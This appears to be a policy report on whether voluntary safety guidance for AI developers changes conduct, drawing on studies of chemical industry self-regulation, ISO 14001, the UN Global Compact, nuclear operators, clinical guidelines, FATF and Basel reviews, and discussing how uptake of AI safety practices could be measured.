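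A year later, 22 political leaders asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has also said that states may choose different approaches to overseeing models. The October scientists allowed for a long negotiation by asking developers to adopt strict containment voluntarily at once, while governments work on formal oversight.

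How well it can do that job depends on the practice. Keeping test agents off the internet is somewhat inconvenient, but a breach can embarrass a developer and expose it to lawsuits, so most developers should be willing to do it if they expect their rivals to do the same. Delaying the release of a leading model for months is much closer to the second game, because a developer that waits could lose its best customers to one that doesn't. A scientific panel's reputation is unlikely to make up for that loss.

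## Whether voluntary guidance has changed conduct in other fields

In 1989, American chemical companies promised to pollute less. Keeping the promise was expensive, because a firm had to buy new equipment that its competitors might not buy. A federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could later check whether the companies had kept their word. The results on pollution were poor. Voluntary programmes in other fields have sometimes done better, though the evidence for them is often weaker.

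### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association therefore made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

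Many of the practices were loosely defined. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel persistent offenders but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit, given its size and branch of the industry. They measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate, and whether members improved faster than non-members.

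Members polluted more than similar firms at the start and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That stricter method relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the rest. King and Lenox found no benefit with either method. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which the association could easily have presented as a success for its programme.

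### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members may differ from non-members before it starts. The observed gap between the two groups is

gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed anyway.

Suppose members own old plants that are hard to clean up. Without the programme, they would have cut emissions by 2 per cent a year, while non-members cut theirs by 5 per cent. If the programme adds 2 percentage points, members cut emissions by 4 per cent, which is still less than non-members, even though the programme helped. Now suppose instead that members had already planned a clean-up and would have cut emissions by 7 per cent anyway. The programme could add nothing and still appear to have added 2 points.

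This *selection bias* could have distorted King and Lenox's main result in either direction, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work on Responsible Care. They looked for a factor that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, and used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme for reasons unconnected with Louisiana.

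*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so the extra pollution offset between three and four years of reductions.

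One weakness of the method is that what a company does in one state can affect its plants in another. Dow might apply what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the programme look better than it was, or postpone work in Louisiana to fund work in New Jersey, which would make it look worse. The early version, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no effect on pollution relative to a plant's size, though a few calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but nobody using these data has found that the original programme reduced members' pollution on average.

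The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of roughly 70 per cent. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This may explain why the programme's results differed so much, though the studies did not test it. If so, AI developers may follow guidance on containing their test agents more readily than guidance on harms that mainly affect other people.

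The trade association began to reform the programme in 2002. One of its officials responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed certification by an independent auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members with other chemical plants before and after that change. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) summarises their results, reporting that members began to pollute less than non-members. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme.

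### Outside audits under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A factory reviews its practices, makes a plan, assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but certification requires an outside audit. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

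In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of clean-air rules. On raw averages, certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, though these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall average.

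After correcting for selection, Potoski and Prakash put the benefit of certification at about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The correction implies that the facilities that chose certification would otherwise have broken the rules more often than average. It relies partly on the assumption that a facility's earlier emissions affect its later compliance only by influencing whether it seeks certification. That assumption may be wrong, because a facility with higher emissions may also have more equipment that can fail. But simpler methods also showed that certified facilities complied better.

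Their companion study of more than 3,000 American facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than the rest. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) covered 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and found that 1 per cent more certification was associated with about 0.064 per cent less sulphur dioxide. The association is small, and countries with many certificates differ from others in many ways.

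Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment. Their results suggest that certification can reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but they found no similar evidence for small firms or for waste sent off site. Berliner and Prakash cite a British study in which certified sites complied with regulations no better than others. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between countries, since Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's regulations are.

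ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, is a direct counterpart to ISO 14001, and companies can also be certified to it. The auditor examines how the organisation manages its AI systems and does not certify that any particular model is safe. The American studies of ISO 14001 measured compliance with detailed pollution laws. Where a country has few laws on AI, a certified company has less to comply with, so certification may change its conduct less.

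### The UN Global Compact

The closest precedent for a UN-backed text aimed at companies is the UN Global Compact, which began in July 2000. Members support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and is then supposed to publish a yearly account of its progress, which the Compact does not verify. The Compact at first removed members from its list after four years without a report, and later shortened the limit to two years.

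The Compact's founders chose this design deliberately. John Ruggie, who contributed much of the thinking behind it, called its core a "learning forum". He expected good practices to drive out bad ones as companies shared case studies and faced advocacy and competition. Georg Kell, its director, said the Compact kept its entry requirements low so that firms with serious problems could join and improve. Critics feared that companies would use the UN's name to hide poor conduct, a practice they called "bluewashing" after the colour of the UN flag.

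Berliner and Prakash tested these claims on about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. They compared changes at companies that joined with changes at those that did not, matched members with similar non-members, and used instrumental variables, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had. Members did worse than non-members on the fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, which are expensive to change, and improved only on more superficial ones. Because the sample was American, the result may not apply to companies in poorer countries, which might have more to learn from the case studies.

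The "common reference baseline" for AI safety that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want the UN to assemble could have the same problem as the Compact. If companies could advertise their endorsement of the baseline without anyone checking whether they followed it, a careless developer would improve its reputation as much as a careful one. The UN could avoid this by publishing the text without inviting companies to sign it, or by letting them claim to follow it only if they produce evidence for each practice.

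### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They knew that a worse accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Federal law also required them to help pay compensation if the damages from an accident at another company's reactor exceeded that company's insurance.

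About every two years, INPO sends a team of around twenty people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and managers from other operators. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews, interview staff and compare what they see with detailed written standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

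The ratings also affect insurance costs, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, considers them when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Operators also risk action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

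Peer pressure could be slow to work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the company a scathing letter about its management. The company's chairman and president left in 1988.

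American reactors improved greatly. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

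However, nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty in other concentrated industries. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and companies had commercial reasons to run their reactors better. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that when states deregulated electricity and larger companies bought the plants, operating performance rose by about 10 per cent.

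INPO's inspectors also missed damage to the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, as did the commission. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a similar institute is at least conceivable. But American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from another state could inspect a plant without learning anything that would help take customers from its owner. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI's next model could learn a great deal that would help Google. Inspectors from a body that no developer controls would reduce that problem, though they would know less about how the newest models work.

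### Doctors and clinical guidelines

Medical guidelines are the closest match to voluntary guidance from scientific panels, because doctors can usually depart from them. Researchers can also check patients' records to see what doctors did.

Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues (2003) reviewed the care of 6,712 adults in twelve American metropolitan areas against 439 indicators of good practice. Patients received 54.9 per cent of the recommended care overall, ranging from 78.7 per cent for cataracts to 10.5 per cent for alcohol dependence. In a similar Australian study, William Runciman and colleagues (2012) found appropriate care in 57 per cent of eligible encounters.

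These figures show that a respected panel can publish sound advice that practitioners often do not follow. They do not measure how much the guidelines changed doctors' behavior. Doctors would have given some of the recommended care without any guideline, and they sometimes have a good reason to depart from one, for instance because a patient has another illness.

The wording of advice partly explains whether people follow it. Richard Grol and colleagues (1998) recorded 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch family doctors. The doctors followed clear recommendations 67 per cent of the time and vague ones 36 per cent. They were also less likely to follow advice that was controversial or required them to change their routines. The study was observational, and guideline groups may write more vaguely about problems that are harder to treat, so wording probably explains only part of the gap.

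Trials give much firmer evidence about what happens after publication. In *audit and feedback*, someone measures how often doctors follow a recommendation and shows them the result, often beside their colleagues' figures. Noah Ivers and colleagues found 292 studies for the latest review of this method, published in 2025 by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. On average, feedback raised the share of patients who received the desired care by 6.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4.1 to 8.2. The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the comparisons showed no gain.

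Feedback worked better when doctors had plenty of room to improve. It also worked better when it compared them with top performers, covered their own work rather than their team's and came with a plan of action. It can also work at very low cost. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) studied 1,581 English medical practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most of their neighbours. England's chief medical officer wrote to the doctors in a randomly chosen half to tell them so. Over the next six months, the practices that were sent letters prescribed 3.3 per cent fewer antibiotics than the other half.

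Hospitals and banks that use AI could get similar feedback. A professional body could tell each hospital what share of its AI systems it had tested on local cases before use, and what share the best hospitals had tested. If hospitals had been testing half of their systems, and the feedback had the average effect seen in medicine, the share would rise to about 56 per cent. The method suits deployers better than developers of frontier models, because there are too few of these developers for such comparisons to be very informative and they have more to lose by waiting.

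### Which differences between the programmes matter

The programmes differ in several ways at once, so their results alone cannot show which feature mattered.

| | Who checks | Cost of falling short | Exposure to others' accidents | Clarity of the practice | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The company itself | Mild pressure from peers | High, through reputation | Often loose | No reduction in pollution; fewer accidents |
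| ISO 14001 | An outside auditor, for certified sites | Possible loss of the certificate | Low | Clear about management, not about results | Better legal compliance in the US; mixed elsewhere |
| UN Global Compact | Nobody | Removal for failing to report | Low | Broad principles | Worse on costly measures |
| INPO | Teams that include other operators' staff | Higher premiums, embarrassment, a possible visit from the regulator | Very high | Detailed | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
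| Clinical guidelines | Usually nobody, unless there is an audit | Usually none | Low | Varies | 55–57 per cent adherence; feedback adds about 6 points |

Monitoring is the best-supported explanation for changes in conduct. The medical trials randomly assigned feedback, and the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned independent auditors. Responsible Care's improvement after 2005 also supports this explanation, although the association had changed its codes as well. The contrast between ISO 14001 and the original Responsible Care is weaker evidence. Potoski and Prakash attribute it to the outside audit but call this a conjecture. Most AI developers still assess themselves against safety frameworks they wrote, much as chemical companies did in the 1990s. The external auditors in the White House accord would bring the six signatories closer to the later version of Responsible Care, if the auditors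 are independent and have enough access.

The case for penalties depends largely on comparing INPO with Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that INPO worked because a regulator stood behind it, but they add that it also had fewer members and less competition. Any of these could explain the difference. The medical trials show that professionals can change their behaviour without a penalty, at least when the change is easy and they already agree with its aim. A developer that would lose customers by following a practice, as in the two-company game, is in a different position.

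A shared danger seems to help companies agree on a code, but it does not make them follow it. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. Chemical companies had seen the Bhopal disaster damage their reputation, but those that joined the industry's code still did not pollute less. AI developers have a similar problem, because last summer's incidents at a few companies led to calls for rules on all of them. But unlike a local electricity monopoly, an AI developer can also win customers from a rival that has had an accident.

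The evidence on clarity is suggestive. Besides the Dutch doctors, there is the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Total releases met both targets, which were precise enough for everyone to see this. But Vidovic and colleagues list studies on both sides of the debate over whether voluntary programmes work. The effect of 33/50 is itself disputed, partly because releases were already falling. Even with a precise target, researchers need to know what companies would have done without the programme to judge whether it worked.

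For most AI practices, that comparison is not yet possible. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required both members and non-members to report their emissions from 1987, two years before the programme began. No comparable public record covers AI companies. If governments want to know in 2030 whether a set of safety practices worked, they need to collect the same information from companies that do and don't follow them, preferably starting before the practices are published.

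## How uptake is measured

Suppose an international body publishes a set of safety practices for the ten companies that build the most capable AI models. Two years later, nine companies have signed up to them, seven have published a policy based on them, four have shown evidence of acting on them, and two have passed an outside check. Uptake is 90 per cent if it means signing up and 20 per cent if it means passing an outside check, so a minister and a critic could truthfully report very different figures.

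### Levels of uptake

| Level | What the company has done | Companies | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Signed the guidance or publicly supported it | 9 | 90% |
| Written policy | Put the practices into its own published rules | 7 | 70% |
| Implementation | Shown evidence of carrying them out | 4 | 40% |
| Verified implementation | Let outsiders check, and passed | 2 | 20% |
| Effect on harm | Caused less harm than it would have without the guidance | Unknown | Unknown |

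The figures for the higher levels are minimums. Some of the six companies that showed no evidence may follow the practices privately. Two passes are also a much better result if outsiders checked only three companies than if they checked all ten. A useful report would therefore state how many companies passed, how many failed and how many nobody checked.

Companies also differ in size. If the two companies that passed account for 60 per cent of all AI use, verified uptake is 20 per cent by number of companies and 60 per cent by share of use.

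Effect on harm needs separate evidence, because all ten companies could carry out a practice perfectly and prevent nothing if the practice doesn't work.

### Six ways to collect the evidence

The cheapest method is to ask the companies, as the OECD does for the Hiroshima code. Their answers tend to be too favourable, sometimes because a manager at headquarters doesn't know that a team skipped a test. Research on doctors gives an idea of the size of the error. Alyce Adams and colleagues (1999) reviewed studies that compared doctors' reports of following guidelines with more objective evidence, such as patients' records. The doctors typically overstated their adherence by 27 percentage points.

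Researchers can instead **score public documents**, which is how most scorecards of AI companies work. Anyone can repeat the exercise and dispute a score. But a company that tests carefully will score badly if it publishes little, and a good policy team may earn a company a high score whatever its engineers do.

**Interviews** can show how a practice works day today, such as whether anybody has ever delayed a release because of a failed test. But the company usually chooses who is interviewed, and its staff may fear for their jobs. Interviewers can reduce these problems by choosing the staff themselves and separately asking people at different levels the same questions.

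An **audit** goes further because the auditor sees internal records, but an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Small samples are another weakness. If a bank uses 100 AI systems and never tested ten of them, an auditor who picks five systems at random has a 58 per cent chance of missing all ten.

Incident data come closest to measuring harm, but the number of reported incidents depends on how willing companies are to report them. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and reports half of them, so the public sees 10. If it then adopts better practices, has only 15 incidents and reports 80 per cent of them, the public sees 12. The company's record appears to have got worse, although incidents fell by a quarter.

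Researchers can count citations of the guidance in laws and official policies. Citation counts show how widely governments refer to a text, but not whether anyone follows it. They can also miss laws that borrow a practice without naming its source or give guidance force without citing it. California's SB 53, for example, refers to international standards only in general terms, so a search for a particular text's title could miss the law's effect on that text's uptake.

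Because these methods fail in different ways, a panel learns most by comparing them. If a company reports that it tests every model and its published policy requires this, but an auditor finds test records for only half of its models, the disagreement is more informative than an average of the three.

### Weights and raters

Many scorecards combine several indicators into one number, and the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Suppose company A scores 90 out of 100 for its written policy and 30 for outside verification, while company B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, B leads by 65 to 60. If the written policy counts for 80 per cent, A leads by 78 to 62.

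An average also lets a company offset a serious gap with good marks elsewhere. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, limits this in its reviews of national banking rules. Under its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the worst grade for any component, though reviewers may depart from this if they explain why. A similar limit would suit AI safety, since a thorough incident policy does not make up for leaving a dangerous model unprotected against theft.

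Raters also have to agree on what they are seeing. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two people who give most companies a pass will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters read 50 company policies. Each passes 40 of them, and they give the same verdict on 40. Observed agreement is 0.80, but chance alone would produce 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters with that result need clearer criteria before their scores can support a small difference between two companies.

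The calculation is meaningful only if the raters work separately, and the Basel Committee's reviewers don't. One expert compares the national rules with the standard and lists the differences, and a second checks the list for items to remove. The second expert doesn't normally read all the rules, so this procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding differences the first expert missed.

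### Money laundering: laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has 40 recommendations for stopping criminals and terrorists from moving money through the financial system. The recommendations are not a treaty, but 205 jurisdictions have committed to them, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. Experts from other governments evaluate each country. The country has no say in who evaluates it, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*.

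The evaluators give two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they spend about four months checking whether the country has the laws and regulations that each recommendation calls for, and rate the country on each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves eleven outcomes, such as understanding its risks and supervising its banks. These ratings are high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate rating means the country achieves the outcome to some extent but needs major improvements.

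In April 2022, FATF (2022) published averages for 120 jurisdictions, counting the top two ratings on each scale as satisfactory.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

About half of the countries (52 per cent) had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were effective at it. A parliament can create a register of owners in one session, but somebody then has to check the entries, punish false ones and get the information to investigators in time. Results were worse still for preventive measures by banks, lawyers, estate agents and others in the private sector, with 97 per cent of countries rated low or moderate.

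Part of the gap arises because FATF updated the technical ratings when countries improved their laws after an evaluation, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, reporting that technical compliance rose by an average of 12 percentage points in 113 jurisdictions with follow-up reports. Subtracting 12 points from the 76 per cent would still leave a gap of more than 40 points.

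The 2022 report appears to be the latest to average both ratings across the whole network. Newer evidence also suggests a gap between technical compliance and effectiveness. FATF's annual report for 2024–25 put technical compliance above 75 per cent in all its major areas of work, according to NGM, an Australian firm. In December 2025, Investment Officer quoted Kateryna Boguslavska, who works on the Basel AML Index, as saying that the gap exists globally. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) reported that FATF found in July 2026 that more jurisdictions had assessed the risks of virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, but treated the effective use of those assessments as a separate matter.

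FATF has since begun a new round of evaluations that focuses more on results. It published the first two reports in December 2025 and adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February, according to FATF (2026). Reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June. Each country now gets a list of the most important improvements to make, with deadlines.

Even the effectiveness rating does not measure how much money criminals launder. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody could properly evaluate the system without better data. The Basel AML Index, which scores countries' vulnerability to money laundering from 0 to 10, does not measure the amount laundered either, because it combines indicators such as laws, corruption and financial transparency. Its average fell from 5.30 to 5.28 in 2025, a change that the Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index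 2025 reveals uneven progress in the global fight* (2025) calls statistically insignificant.

AI evaluators could adopt the same two kinds of rating. A developer would get one rating for having a rule that outsiders must test each model before release, and another for whether the testers had enough time and access and whether the developer fixed what they found.

### Bank capital: standards and national rules

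The Basel Committee's standards cover, among other things, how much capital a bank should hold to absorb losses. They have no legal force until members put them into their own laws. The members come from 28 jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to the committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*.

In 2012 the Basel Committee set up a programme to check whether members do what they agreed. Part of it relies on members' own reports of which standards they have adopted. The committee reported that by 30 September 2026 three-quarters of members had published rules for the final part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Only 47 per cent had brought all of those rules into effect, although the agreed start date was 1 January 2023. The revised credit risk rules were in effect in about 85 per cent of jurisdictions, and the revised market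 risk rules in more than 40 per cent.

The uptake rate also depends on which jurisdictions are counted. The committee counts the European Union as one jurisdiction here and leaves out Russia, which has not updated its information since September 2021. That leaves 19, so the 47 per cent is presumably nine of them. If the committee counted Russia as not having implemented the rules, the figure would be 45 per cent. The difference is small, but an AI survey that left out every company that failed to reply could greatly overstate uptake.

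The other part is peer review, in which experts from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text line by line, looking for differences of substance as well as wording. They estimate how much each difference matters, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60 per cent of the relevant assets. For example, a bank with 8 billion euros of capital and 100 billion of risk-weighted assets under its national rules has a capital ratio of 8 per cent. If its risk-weighted assets would be 110 billion under the Basel text, the true ratio is 7.3 per cent, and the national rules overstate it by 0.7 percentage points.

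The reviewers grade the rules compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant, according to the effect on financial stability and fair competition. In December 2025, the Basel Committee published reviews of British rules on stable funding and on large loans to single borrowers, and found both sets of rules largely compliant. The committee published its first reviews of the leverage ratio, a simpler measure of capital, in October 2026. Its reviews of the revised rules on risk-weighted assets will continue until 2030.

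These grades measure written policy well, but they don't measure anything else. If the national rule matches the standard, the reviewers are not expected to check whether banks follow it. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess the quality of supervision separately. The Basel Committee can also study whether banks calculate their ratios consistently, but it is waiting for members to finish implementing the latest reforms before doing so again.

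Carney (2025), writing for the American Bankers Association, wanted the reviews to put substance over form and give the United States credit for its conservative rules. Under the committee's November 2025 handbook, reviewers should concentrate on substance, but a strict rule in one area still cannot offset a gap in another. That seems right, because a bank could move its riskiest business into the gap.

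### Improving the score instead of the conduct

When a score matters, people work to improve the score. In a sample of 59 countries, FATF found that nearly two-thirds had finished their risk assessments in the year before the evaluators visited. The prospect of a visit had prompted useful work, but finishing so late left little time to act on the results. FATF has also complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to new laws.

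Some last-minute changes are real improvements. Basel members can correct their rules until a cut-off date shortly before the review ends, and the grade reflects the corrected version. Because the corrections must be legally binding, a country cannot quietly drop them after the review. The published report lists the corrections, so readers can see what the review achieved.

Banks have found better opportunities to flatter their figures in the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposures. A bank with 4 billion euros of capital and 120 billion of exposures has a ratio of 3.3 per cent. If it cuts short-term lending to bring exposures down to 100 billion on the last day of the quarter, it can report 4 per cent and start lending again the next morning. The committee criticised this practice, according to the GlobalCapital headline *BCBS consults on leverage ratio, castigates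 bank ‘window dressing’*. In 2019 it agreed that large international banks should also disclose figures based on daily averages for the type of lending most involved, which makes a temporary cut less useful.

Return visits also help measure uptake. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023, after FATF found weaknesses in its controls. In June 2026, FATF made an initial finding that the country had substantially completed its plan, but still wanted to send assessors to verify that the reforms had begun and would last.

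An AI developer could make itself look more compliant than it is by giving outsiders plenty of time with one famous model and skipping the tests for less prominent ones. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing the criteria in advance, so that companies know what good conduct is, and later choosing at random which models or deployments to check.

### How much of a change the guidance caused

Suppose the share of signatories that use outside testers rises from 30 to 60 per cent after the guidance appears. It would be tempting to credit the guidance with all 30 points. But over the same period, the share among companies that did not sign rises from 20 to 45 per cent, perhaps because customers began to ask for tests. The usual estimate, known as *difference in differences*, subtracts one rise from the other:

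(60 − 30) − (45 − 20) = 30 − 25 = 5 percentage points.

This is correct only if signatories would have improved by the same 25 points without signing. Selection bias may make that assumption false. Researchers can partly test it by looking at earlier years. If future signatories were already improving faster than the rest, the 5 points may have nothing to do with the guidance.

The method also assumes that the guidance did not affect non-signatories. If they copied the practice from signatories, some of their 25 points are due to the guidance, and the estimate of 5 is too low.

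Both assumptions are weak for frontier AI because only a handful of companies have trained frontier models. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read one another's safety frameworks and sell to many of the same customers, so a practice can easily spread to companies that did not sign. The few that refuse to sign may also differ from the rest in size, nationality or business model, which would make them a poor guide to what signatories would have done if they had not signed.

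A small sample also makes the estimate unreliable. If there are ten signatories, the rise from 30 to 60 per cent means that three more companies adopted the practice. If one of those three had decided otherwise, signatories would have reached only 50 per cent and the estimated effect would have been minus 5 points, reversing the conclusion.

FATF credits its evaluations with raising technical compliance from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent a decade later. That is plausible, since countries often changed their laws soon after a poor rating. But almost every country takes part, so nobody can observe what would have happened without FATF.

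Researchers could measure uptake much better among deployers than among developers, because there are thousands of deployers. A health service could send new guidance, with help in using it, to a random half of its clinics in the first year and to the rest in the second. With 1,000 clinics in each half and about half of all clinics following the practice, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of around 4.4 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish an effect of 5 points from none. For developers, a panel may have to rely more on tracing individual decisions, for instance through dated records showing that a company added a test after the guidance appeared and cited the guidance as the reason.

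### What nobody has measured

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, including laws, codes of ethics and technical standards, and that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported this as more than 40 frameworks and guidelines, which understates the problem because a single type can include many separate texts. The Panel's members described the evidence of effectiveness as thin and warned that governance could become symbolic without better measurement. For most of the instruments, nobody knows whether they have worked or failed.

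Common assessments of a country's capacity to govern AI count investments, training programmes and institutions. These are inputs, and a country can have all three and still be unable to examine a model. Human oversight is similarly hard to assess because nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement. A hospital could do so by adding 50 letters with known errors to those its AI system has sorted and recording how many the staff correct. If they correct 20, the policy that a human checks every letter provides much less protection than it seems to.

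To judge whether a set of safety practices worked, a panel would need at least the following records.

- A list of every organisation that the guidance covers, including those that refused to sign, with some measure of how widely people use its systems.
- The date on which each organisation endorsed the guidance, and dated copies of its policies.
- For each practice, what the organisation did, to which model or system, and when.
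- Who verified it, who paid them, what access they had, and every result, including failures.
- Serious incidents under a common definition, with the number of runs or uses in which they could have happened.
- The same information from before the guidance appeared.

The UN Panel has no power to demand these records, but governments could ask their AI testing institutes to collect them and let the Panel's members assess them. Some details would have to stay confidential, particularly weaknesses attackers could still exploit, but the institutes could publish totals and let independent researchers examine the rest under agreed conditions.

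An institute could keep such records for frontier developers because there are so few of them. It could not do so for every hospital, bank and school that uses AI, but it could survey a random sample. If 400 hospitals answered, it could estimate the share that follow a practice to within about 5 percentage points, provided that the hospitals that did not answer were as likely to follow it as those that did.

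## What the measurements show for AI companies

No public record of AI companies comes close to that list, so researchers must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. The researchers' scorecards provide a good deal of evidence about endorsement and written policy, some about implementation, and almost none about whether the guidance has prevented harm.

### Six sets of results

In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including testing models with simulated attacks, protecting them from theft and marking AI-made pictures. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for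 evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. On average, a company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 per cent. If each said yes about 53 per cent of the time, chance alone would have produced 50 per cent agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only about 0.5. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. The final scores are reliable enough to separate OpenAI from Apple, but not to rank OpenAI above Anthropic, which satisfied one indicator fewer.

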